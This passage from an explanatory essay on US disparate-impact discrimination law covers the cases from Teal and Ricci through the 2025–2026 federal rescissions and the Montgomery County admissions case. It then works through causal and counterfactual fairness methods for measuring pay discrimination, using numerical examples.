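| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 | 35 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who took the exam | 23% | 13.5% |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |

The Supreme Court voted five to four to reject Connecticut's argument that it could not be liable because Black candidates had done better overall. Justice William Brennan pointed out that Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The exam had kept the four plaintiffs out of the later stages, and promoting other Black candidates was not a defense to their claim. The state could still try to prove that the exam was job related.

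Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups. The plaintiffs' only evidence against the exam was a group statistic, so he thought it inconsistent to ignore the group's final result. He also warned that employers might give up tests or hire by quota. His first objection has some force, because a statistic about 48 people does not show that any one of them failed because of race. Even so, *Teal* remains the law, and in *Wards Cove* White repeated its rule that a claimant can attack a particular practice even if the final workforce is balanced.

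The last row of Connecticut's figures shows who benefited from the correction. Black candidates who passed the exam were about two and a half times as likely to be promoted as white candidates who passed. The 22 Black candidates who failed gained nothing, although they were the only Black candidates the exam had harmed. The correction also gave the white candidates who passed a possible claim of disparate treatment. The state could not now solve the problem by lowering the pass mark for Black candidates alone, because since 1991 subsection (l) has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

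Federal agencies have been more lenient than the Court. Under the 1978 guidelines, they usually do not act against one stage of a selection process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. This policy covers which cases the agencies bring, and it gives an employer no defence when someone like Teal sues.

The same problem can arise with pay. Among the ten employees in the earlier example, the women earn $25,000 less than the men in total. If the employer gives $25,000 to the two best-paid women, both groups average $60,000, but the woman earning $50,000 receives nothing. Under the reasoning in *Teal*, she can still challenge the last-salary rule. Paying each woman exactly what the rule cost her would be better, and would probably leave these five with little to claim. But the employer would have to work out each woman's loss, and if it kept the rule, the next woman it hired would start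 about $4,400 behind. Replacing the rule with a pay scale would remove the cause of the gap.

### Where the doctrine applies in late 2026

The status of disparate impact now differs between federal agencies and courts. Executive orders and Office of Legal Counsel opinions can direct how agencies enforce the law, but they don't bind judges, who follow statutes and Supreme Court decisions. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges haven't had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If an agency abandons the doctrine, the effect therefore depends on whether private people can sue without the agency.

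**Employment.** Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC. De Kervor and Levine (2026), two lawyers who strongly oppose the administration's changes, reported that the agency closed all its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025. Several states, including New York, California and Illinois, also recognise such claims under their own laws.

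The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel agency, OPM, issued a rule removing references to the 1978 guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to publish its own final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. Courts would still need some way to measure disparities and could keep using the ratio as a rule of thumb.

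The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under this law, but on narrower terms than under Title VII. A Mississippi city had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, to bring their pay into line with that of nearby forces. Most older officers had served longer and so received smaller raises. They lost because the city had relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode parts of *Wards Cove* for Title VII but not for the age law, so those parts still apply to age claims.

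**Housing.** In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a non-profit group accused Texas of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black parts of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. Officials had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas less than 10% white, and for 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It relied partly on the Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

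Under safeguards that Justice Anthony Kennedy added, a claimant must show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and a court that finds a violation should focus on removing that policy by race-neutral means. The group later lost in the trial court because it had not identified such a policy. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to rescind its own disparate-impact rule. The repeal would not undo the Court's decision, and tenants and buyers could still sue.

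The agencies' retreat has changed much more for federally funded programmes. Martha Sandoval sued Alabama for offering its driving test only in English, relying on Justice Department regulations under Title VI that prohibited unjustified unequal effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private people cannot enforce such regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI rules. The Transportation Department announced the same change in June 2026 (*USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, Insurance Journal, 2026). De Kervor and Levine also list Agriculture, Commerce, Homeland Security and Interior. People who use programmes funded by these departments now have no federal disparate-impact claim under Title VI, either in court or through the agency,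 although they can still sue over intentional discrimination.

Disparate-impact law is least settled in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act. On 12 June the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Federal Trade Commission that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, arguing that it has no phrase about effects like "otherwise make unavailable" in the housing law or "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII. On this reading, a lender that uses a neutral criterion violates the Act only if the criterion is an intentional proxy for a protected trait. The Commission has since given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons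 Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Courts may still disagree. In *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Co.* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld a disparate-impact verdict against a lender under both the housing and the credit laws, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2026. But the argument about wording is serious, and lenders will use it. They may also have another defence, because the Act protects anyone who follows an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. It is unclear whether the Bureau's deletion of the effects test is enough to give lenders that protection. The question matters less for mortgage borrowers, who can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, than for people turned down for car loans, who cannot.

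## When avoiding disparate impact becomes disparate treatment

Employers that find a disparity often try to remove it before anyone sues, and some ways of removing it break the rule against disparate treatment. Critics of disparate-impact law think this conflict is built into it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Title VII makes an employer liable for a practice with unequal effects unless it can justify the practice.
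2. An employer can lower that risk by checking its results by race and sex, and changing its decisions until the gaps shrink.
3. Changing a decision because of the race or sex of the people it affects is disparate treatment.

If all three are true, the law pushes employers towards conduct that it also forbids. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the disparate-impact provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales".

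How far the argument succeeds depends on what the employer changes. Suppose the employer that hired 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women chose them with a strength test. Hiring six of the women who failed would raise the adverse impact ratio to 0.80, but a man who failed with the same score would then miss the job because of his sex. The employer could instead throw out the results and test everyone again, which would hurt the people who passed. Or it could keep this round's results and write a new test for the next round that measures only the strength the job needs. Every future applicant would take the same test, but the employer would have changed it because of how women did on the old one. Judges and scholars disagree most about whether that kind of motive is enough for disparate treatment.

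### Voluntary affirmative action plans

The Supreme Court first allowed an open racial preference under Title VII in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). In 1974, five of the 273 skilled craftworkers at Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, were Black, while Black people made up about 39% of the area's workforce. Kaiser had hired experienced craftworkers from outside, and craft unions had long excluded Black workers. The company and the union agreed to train existing staff instead, and reserved half the places for Black employees until their share of the craft jobs roughly matched their share of the local workforce. Seven Black and six white employees won places in the first year. Kaiser rejected some white workers who had more seniority than the Black trainees, and one of them, Brian Weber, sued.

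Justice William Brennan admitted that Weber's argument from the words of Title VII had some force, but his opinion for the Court upheld the plan, by five votes to two. He reasoned that Congress had passed the Act to open jobs to Black workers and would not have forbidden private companies to pursue the same goal. He also relied on subsection (j), where Congress wrote that nothing in Title VII requires preferences. He thought that if Congress had meant to ban voluntary preferences, it would have written that nothing in Title VII permits them. Justice William Rehnquist argued in a long dissent that the text banned all racial discrimination and that the bill's supporters had repeatedly promised it would.

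Justice Harry Blackmun voted with Brennan for a reason closer to the collision argument. An employer with Kaiser's history could expect a suit from Black workers if it did nothing and from white workers if it acted. Quoting a lower-court judge, he described such employers as walking "a high tightrope without a net beneath them". He would have let an employer respond to an "arguable violation" of Title VII without proving that it had broken the law.

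*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended *Weber* to sex and to a public employer. None of the 238 skilled craft workers at a county transport agency in California was a woman, although women made up 36.4% of the local labour market. Two of the candidates for a job as road dispatcher were Paul Johnson, who scored 75 in an interview, and Diane Joyce, who scored 73. A second panel recommended Johnson. The director, who could choose any of the seven qualified candidates, considered sex as one factor and chose Joyce. The Supreme Court upheld the choice by six votes to three.

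Under these two cases, a plan must meet three conditions. The first is a manifest imbalance, meaning a visible group disparity in a type of job that employers have traditionally reserved for one group. The employer can compare its staff with the local labour market for jobs that need no special training, but for skilled jobs it must compare them with people who have the skills. The imbalance doesn't need to be large enough to support a lawsuit against the employer, because Brennan worried that employers would otherwise not adopt voluntary plans, to avoid producing evidence against themselves.

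The plan must also not "unnecessarily trammel" the interests of other workers. Kaiser dismissed nobody and left half the training places open to white staff. Johnson kept his job, pay and seniority, and he could apply for the next promotion. The plan must be temporary, and the employer may use it to attain a balance but not to maintain one. Anyone who challenges the plan must prove that it does not meet the requirements.

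The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these limits in *Taxman v. Board of Education of Piscataway* (1996). A New Jersey school board had to lay off one of two business teachers with equal seniority and qualifications. It kept the department's only Black teacher for the sake of diversity and dismissed Sharon Taxman, who was white. The court ruled for Taxman because Black teachers were not underrepresented in the district, so the board was not correcting an imbalance, and because losing a job is a much heavier burden than missing a promotion. In 2026 the same court held that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision, as the Office of Legal Counsel noted in its June opinion to the EEOC.

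### Ricci v. DeStefano

New Haven, Connecticut, had no affirmative action plan of this kind when it held promotion exams for its fire department in 2003. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) reports the following results.

| Exam and group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58% | |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
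| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

The city had eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain, and its rules required it to fill each one from the three highest scorers left on the list. At most two of the first promotions could have gone to Hispanic candidates, and the rest would have gone to white candidates. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The civil service board split two to two on whether to use them, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia and had paid someone to record the textbooks on tape for him.

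Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, started from the rule against disparate treatment. The city had rejected the results because the successful candidates were mostly white, and this race-based decision was unlawful unless the city had a valid defence. The firefighters argued that the city had to prove the exams really were unlawful. Kennedy thought this would discourage employers from fixing problems voluntarily. The city argued that it needed only an honest belief that they were unlawful, which he thought would encourage employers to discard results at the first sign of a disparity. He adopted a standard from the Court's constitutional cases, under which an employer must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before it acts on race to avoid that liability.

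The pass rates fell far short of the four-fifths rule, which showed a serious disparity. But the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not related to the job or that it had refused a better alternative. The consultant that designed the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and deliberately sought the views of minority firefighters. The city also had little evidence that weighting the written and oral parts differently would have been as valid. Kennedy concluded that fear of a lawsuit did not justify penalising the people who had passed, and the Court ruled for them without a trial.

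Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a good point about the exams in her dissent. The written part counted for 60% of the score because of an old union contract, and nobody had shown that the job called for that weighting. Nearby Bridgeport gave more weight to the oral part and had more minority officers. She would have let an employer act if it had good cause to think its test could not survive a challenge.

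Kennedy wrote that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for everyone, regardless of race. But once the employer has announced the rules and people have studied for the test, it cannot throw out the results because it dislikes their racial pattern.

It is unclear why the timing should matter so much. In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), the law professor Richard Primus set out competing readings of *Ricci*. On a broad reading, the city went wrong simply by acting on a racial disparity, so almost any response to disparate impact would be disparate treatment, including a court order to replace a test. On a narrower reading, which Primus preferred, the city went wrong by taking something away from identifiable people who had earned it. Kennedy's remark about designing tests in advance fits the narrower reading better, because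 a better test for future candidates takes nothing away from such people.

The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in *United States v. Brennan* (2011). New York City's education board had settled a disparate-impact case over its hiring of school custodians by giving Black, Hispanic, Asian and female custodians permanent posts and backdated seniority, which lowered the relative seniority of white male custodians. The court held that the board could not defend these awards as an affirmative action plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*, because such a plan sets fair procedures for the future and the board had given benefits to selected individuals. The board therefore needed a strong basis in evidence for the awards. The court applied this *Ricci* standard to sex as well as race.

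A women-only raise looks more like New York's backdated seniority than Kaiser's training programme. To rely on *Ricci*, the employer would need strong evidence both that its last-salary rule caused the women's lower pay and that it either could not justify the rule or had refused a workable alternative. But an employer with that evidence could replace the rule with a pay scale, and it would then need a separate reason to give women extra money.

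New Haven's legal trouble continued after *Ricci*. Kennedy had suggested that if Black firefighters later sued over the exams, the city could defend itself by showing that discarding the results would have made it liable for disparate treatment. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who had done very well on the oral part, then sued over the 60% weight given to the written part. In 2011 the Second Circuit let his case go ahead because he had not been a party to *Ricci*.

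### The constitutional challenge

*Ricci* was decided under Title VII, and Kennedy declined to say whether an employer with a strong basis in evidence would also satisfy the Equal Protection Clause. Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate-impact law itself is constitutional.

Because the Clause does not bind private firms, critics argue that the government discriminates indirectly when it passes a law that pressures firms into preferring one race. Their case depends on how much pressure the law creates and whether the government has a good enough reason for it.

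On the second point, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) helps them. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts held that courts couldn't measure whether the universities had achieved their goals, that their racial categories were too crude, that favouring some applicants necessarily disadvantaged others, and that the programmes had no end point. Outside education, he recognised few acceptable reasons for racial preferences, including remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that broke the law. A statistical disparity between groups does not identify any such instance.

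*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) is closer to the collision argument. After a court found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the state drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. This put Louisiana in a position much like New Haven's. Congress had amended Section 2 to cover election rules with discriminatory results, but the Supreme Court held that the section imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

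President Trump had already sided with the critics in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which rejected disparate-impact liability on the ground that it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The Justice Department quoted those words when it announced the June 2026 opinion, but they poorly describe the three steps of proof under Title VII.

The Office of Legal Counsel made the argument in detail on 9 June 2026. It reasoned that nearly every job requirement has unequal effects on some group, so employers who fear liability will balance their workforces by race. It also argued that disparate-impact doctrine protects white and male workers on the same terms as everyone else, which some scholars had denied. If the Office is right, an employer that changes a practice to help one group could face a disparate-impact claim from another.

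The Office proposed saving the statute by adopting three limits, all of which it considered essential, rather than asking courts to strike it down.

- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively related to the job.
- **Causation.** A claimant must identify the practice and give facts, from the start of the case, showing that this practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
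- **Alternatives.** A claimant must prove that another practice would have less unequal effects and serve the employer equally well, counting its cost. If the point is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The causation rule goes only a little beyond what Title VII already requires. The other two rules are much harder to reconcile with existing law. The Supreme Court struck down a high-school graduation requirement in *Griggs*, and in 1991 Congress put the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer. Congress also told courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*, but the Office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that alternatives must be equally effective.

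Because of Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests, the Office reads *Griggs* as a case in which intentional discrimination was a serious risk, even though the trial court found none. This is a plausible account of the facts, but it is hard to reconcile with Burger's statement that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation".

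Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July in a statement summarised in the law firm Husch Blackwell's briefing *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, words that don't mention motive. They objected that the Office relied heavily on Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and neglected the majority's solution to the conflict. They saw *Callais* as a case about deliberate use of race in drawing districts, with little bearing on employment. They also said the Office had offered no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions.

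The last objection matters most, because the constitutional argument fails without that pressure. New Haven's conduct shows that one employer gave in to it. But Michael Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), a law review article, found that claimants had rarely won outside disputes over written tests, which suggests that most employers have little to fear. Few successful suits could also mean that employers quietly adjust their numbers before anyone sues. Neither side has measured how often that happens.

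The officials are right about current law, but they may be too confident about *Callais*. The Court narrowed a statute that Congress had deliberately extended to cover results, and it could treat Title VII the same way. However, these recent decisions concern race. Courts apply a less strict constitutional test to sex, so a challenge to women's disparate-impact claims would be weaker.

### What the EEOC has withdrawn

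The EEOC has acted on the opinion without waiting for a court to rule, starting with its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. These told employers how to adopt plans that consider race or sex. An employer examined its practices for actual or potential adverse impact. If it found a reasonable basis for action, it could set goals and timetables, even if it might have had a good defence to a lawsuit. It could also take account of discrimination by other institutions, such as schools.

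The Office of Legal Counsel thought this fell well short of the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires. It added that the goals had no end point and that the government may not encourage preferences it could not itself impose. It described an argument that *Weber* and *Johnson* no longer stand, but did not adopt it.

The EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its affirmative action guidelines, effective 6 July, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains that the agency considered the guidelines obsolete after four decades of case law and unfair to majority-group employees. Husch Blackwell stressed that only the Supreme Court can overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*, so a plan that meets the test in those cases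 is still lawful.

Nevertheless, employers can no longer defeat a claim by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warned. But Title VII protects employers who relied on an official interpretation before the agency withdrew it, so an employer sued over a decision it made before July can still raise the defence.

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, are no longer in force either. The Office objected mainly to their rules on validation, which listed 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. An employer needed a study only if its procedure had an adverse impact, but it had to examine its results by race and sex to find out. The Office saw this as one way the government forced employers to think about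 race.

The EEOC rescinded the guidelines on 8 December 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The change may not take effect until January 2027, the date that the law firm Ogletree reported from the agency's agenda. The agenda split the work into two rulemakings, one for the guidelines' interpretation of the law and one for their recordkeeping rules, according to another law firm, Seyfarth.

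The rescission changes less in court than at the EEOC. The EEOC has acknowledged that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so judges never had to follow its four-fifths rule. The three other agencies that adopted the guidelines have to make their own decisions. OPM had already dropped its references to them in July but told federal agencies they must still use job-related, professionally developed selection methods, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

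On the same day in December, the EEOC voted two to one to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their staff each year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, gave the collision argument as her reason, saying that employers who know their figures may attract investigators have an incentive to "manage those numbers". Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that the figures help the agency find discrimination. In one case settled in April, the agency learned from them that a waste company with about 50 employees had employed one woman in four years.

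### Montgomery County and the choice of baseline

If employers and schools respond to a disparity by changing a neutral rule, the legal risk depends on how courts treat that rule. The Supreme Court may answer part of this question in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about selective middle schools that it agreed to hear on 19 October 2026. The justices will decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group did badly relative to "its share of the applicant pool" (Somin, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*).

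Whether avoiding disparate impact becomes disparate treatment depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose 1,000 pupils apply for 100 places, and 400 of them are Asian American. Under the old policy, Asian American pupils won 60 places. The school board changes the policy, and they win 45. Their 45% share of places is still above their 40% share of applicants, but they have 15 fewer places than under the old policy.

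The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, compares a group's share of offers with its share of applicants. It adopted this rule in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), about a selective science high school in Virginia. The school board had dropped the entrance exams, reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school and given credit for factors such as poverty. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, but the court concluded that the policy had not harmed Asian Americans as a group because they were about 49% of applicants. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2024, and the Fourth Circuit then applied the same rule to Montgomery County.

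Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected to that refusal. He imagined a school where 15% of the pupils are Black and 10 of the 12 basketball players are. The principal thinks this is too many, and the coach finds a neutral-sounding excuse to remove five of them. The remaining five would still be 42% of the team, so a court that looked only at shares would find no harm. The Montgomery County parents likewise told the Court that under the Fourth Circuit's rule a government could "set specific racial targets, hit them, and avoid even an inquiry" into its motives, Balingit reported. Somin, whose wife was one of the lawyers for the Virginia parents, thinks the rule would license discrimination against Asian Americans and other minorities.

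The school boards have a reasonable case for measuring harm against a group's share of applicants rather than its results under the old policy. Almost any change in admissions takes places from some group, and the old policy was only one of many that a board could have chosen. A judge in the Virginia case warned that using it as the baseline would turn its results into "an immutable quota". The old exam may also have excluded able pupils from poorer schools for no good reason. Montgomery County describes its present policy as a colour-blind lottery, and the higher score it requires from pupils at affluent schools applies to white pupils there too.

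Neither baseline matches the usual test of causation very well. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a government partly motivated by race can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive. Under that approach, a court should compare the new policy with the one the board would have chosen if it had paid no attention to race. If the board would have kept the old policy, Asian American pupils in the example lost 15 places because of race. If it would have made the same changes to help poor pupils of every race, none of those losses were because of race. The best reason to reject the Fourth Circuit's rule is that it can end a case before a court makes this comparison.

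The Court was expected to hear arguments in the months after October, and a decision would normally follow by the summer of 2027. The decision will interpret the Constitution, so it will bind public employers as well as schools. A fire department might rewrite its promotion exam before the next round because few Black firefighters passed the last one. *Ricci* appears to allow that under Title VII. If the justices hold that a neutral rule can be unconstitutional even when a group's share of those selected is no lower than its share of applicants, white firefighters could challenge the new exam even if they still won most of the promotions. The department would then have to defend its reasons for the change.

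## Counterfactual questions: changing the trait or changing the history

The two sides in the Montgomery County case disagree about which baseline to use. An employer that wants to pay a woman what she would have earned as a man also has to choose a baseline, and the raise can be more than four times as large under one baseline as under another.

Take an employer whose pay, in thousands of dollars, follows a simple formula:

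pay = 50 + 10 × rank − 3 if the employee is a woman

A woman of rank 1 earns 50 + 10 − 3 = 57. If we change only the sex that the pay-setter sees, she would earn 60, and the adjustment is 3. But suppose the employer also promotes men more readily, and she would have reached rank 2 as a man. She would then earn 70, and the adjustment is 13.

Both figures put her in the position of a man at a firm that favours men. We could also ask what she would have earned if the firm had favoured nobody. If half the staff at each rank are women, and a fair employer would have spent the same total on each rank as this firm did, everyone would earn 58.5 at rank 1 and 68.5 at rank 2.

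| What we imagine changing | Her pay | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Her sex, at the moment someone sets her pay | 60 | 3 |
| Her sex, from the day she was hired | 70 | 13 |
| The history: nobody's pay ever depended on sex | 58.5 | 1.5 |
| The history: nobody's pay or promotion ever depended on sex | 68.5 | 11.5 |

The figure of 68.5 depends on her still winning the promotion. If the firm has only a few senior posts, she might not, because she would be competing with men on equal terms instead of having their head start.

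*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a choice about which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Someone has to make that choice before any calculation starts.

### Causal graphs and the three steps

Researchers represent such choices with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the example, one arrow runs from sex to pay (the 3) and another from rank to pay. A third runs from sex to rank, because the employer favours men for promotion.

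A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that the graph explains. It also includes background variables, which nothing else in the model causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard version of this theory. Suppose every employee has a record that earns a score from 0 to 100, and that scores are spread evenly over this range among both men and women. The promotion panel demands 60 from a man and 75 from a woman:

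rank = 2 if the score is at least 60 (for a man) or 75 (for a woman), otherwise 1

We can use this equation and the pay formula to compute a counterfactual in three steps, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes from Pearl.

1. **Abduction.** Use what is known about the person to work out the background variables. The woman's file shows a score of 70.
2. **Action.** Replace the value of sex with "man" and leave the other equations alone.
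3. **Prediction.** Run the equations again. A man with 70 points reaches rank 2 and earns 50 + 20 = 70.

The result depends heavily on the first step. If the file is missing, we know only that she is a woman of rank 1, so her score is below 75. One in five such women scores between 60 and 75 and would have been promoted if she were a man. Her expected pay as a man is therefore 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62, although no man at the firm earns 62.

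If we change her sex but hold her rank at 1, we get 60. This isolates the direct effect of sex on pay, while the 13 is the total effect, including the part that passes through rank. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines both measures for the terms that a decision-maker sets, such as the interest rate on a loan. The total effect compares the terms people received with those they would have received in another group. The direct effect makes the same comparison but holds their own characteristics fixed.

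### Tainted controls

An analyst who includes rank in a pay regression has chosen to estimate the direct effect, perhaps without noticing. Rank here is a tainted control, a variable the analyst holds fixed even though discrimination may have shaped it.

Suppose the firm has 100 men and 100 women. The panel's two standards put 40 men and 25 women at rank 2. Men earn 64 on average and women 59.5, a gap of 4.5. A regression that includes rank shows a gap of only 3, because it leaves out the 1.5 due to the difference in rank. If the employer eliminated the gap of 3 but kept its unequal promotion standards, the regression would show no gap.

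Controlling for rank also distorts the comparison. Men at rank 1 have scores below 60 and average 30, while women at rank 1 have scores below 75 and average 37.5. An analyst who compares men and women of the same rank is therefore comparing women with men who are, on average, less qualified.

Leaving rank out can produce the opposite error. If the panel had held everyone to the same standard and fewer women had met it, a model without rank would predict senior pay for some women in junior jobs. So the employer has to examine promotions first, using records from before the panel met. This matters in practice, since Northern Arizona University, for example, used rank to predict its professors' pay.

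Majumdar and colleagues criticise many studies of lending for a similar mistake, treating the amount, length and interest rate of a loan as characteristics of the borrower although the lender chose them. The employer likewise decides an employee's rank, although it looks like part of the employee's own record.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the three steps into a test for predictions made by machine learning. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, A is the protected trait, X is everything else on record, and Ŷ(a) is the prediction the person would receive if the trait were set to a. For a person with trait a and record x, the test requires

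P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the trait. Both sides describe the same person. This differs from comparing two people of different groups who have the same record, and a prediction can pass the test and still treat those two people differently.

The simplest way to pass is to use only information that the trait does not affect. At the example firm, a forecast based on the score passes if the score is unbiased, but one based on rank fails because changing a woman's sex can change her rank.

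Leaving out the trait is not enough, and the test can even require a company to use it. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows who drives red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let

liking for red = 2 × race + aggression

accident cost = 3 × aggression

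where race is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. An insurer that charges by colour alone overcharges the group. One that charges 3 × liking for red − 6 × race gets back exactly 3 × aggression, so a driver would pay the same whatever his or her race. But two drivers who like red equally would then pay different prices because of race. An employer that adjusted test scores in this way would violate subsection (l) of Title VII.

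Kusner and colleagues tested their method by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex had biased both college grades and entrance test scores. They therefore predicted each from race and sex, and used only the differences between the actual and predicted values to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, college grades and test scores directly.

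They checked fairness on data simulated from their own causal model, so the experiment cannot show whether that model is right. The leftover method also treats the whole average difference between groups as an effect of race or sex. An employer that applied it to years of experience would treat the average woman as having as much experience as the average man, whatever the reason for the difference.

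Some effects of a trait may be acceptable. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the usual example. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men, because they more often applied to the most competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues therefore also offer a path-specific version of their test, in which the analyst lists the routes from the trait to the outcome that count as unfair. Anything that lies on none of those routes keeps its actual value when the trait changes:

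P(Ŷ(a, X_ok = x_ok) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, X_ok = x_ok) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X_ok stands for the variables that lie only on acceptable routes. If department choice is one of them, Berkeley does not need to correct for it. In the pay example, treating rank as acceptable gives 60, and treating it as unfair gives 70. The graph shows the routes but not which of them are unfair.

### The questions courts ask

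*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal idea of discrimination in social science experiments, fairness tests for algorithms and American law. The legal version is narrower because a court applying the but-for test, which *Bostock* describes as changing one thing at a time, asks about a particular decision. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, an appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl cites the passage in support of his causal theory, as Phenomenal World (2019) notes. In a claim about pay, "everything else" includes the employee's rank.

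| Claim | What the court imagines changing | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment in setting pay | Her sex, when someone set her pay | 3 |
| Disparate treatment in promotion | Her sex, when the panel met | 10 (from 57 to 67) |
| Equal Pay Act | Nothing; the court compares her with a real man who does equal work | 3 |
| Disparate impact | The employer's practice, for everyone | Depends on the new practice |

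To recover all 13, the woman therefore has to prove two wrongs, and she may be too late to file a charge over one of them. Title VII gives workers at most 300 days to file. Since 2009, each payslip that reflects a discriminatory pay decision has restarted that period. But in *Schuler v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2010), a federal appeals court held that refusing a promotion is not a pay decision for this purpose.

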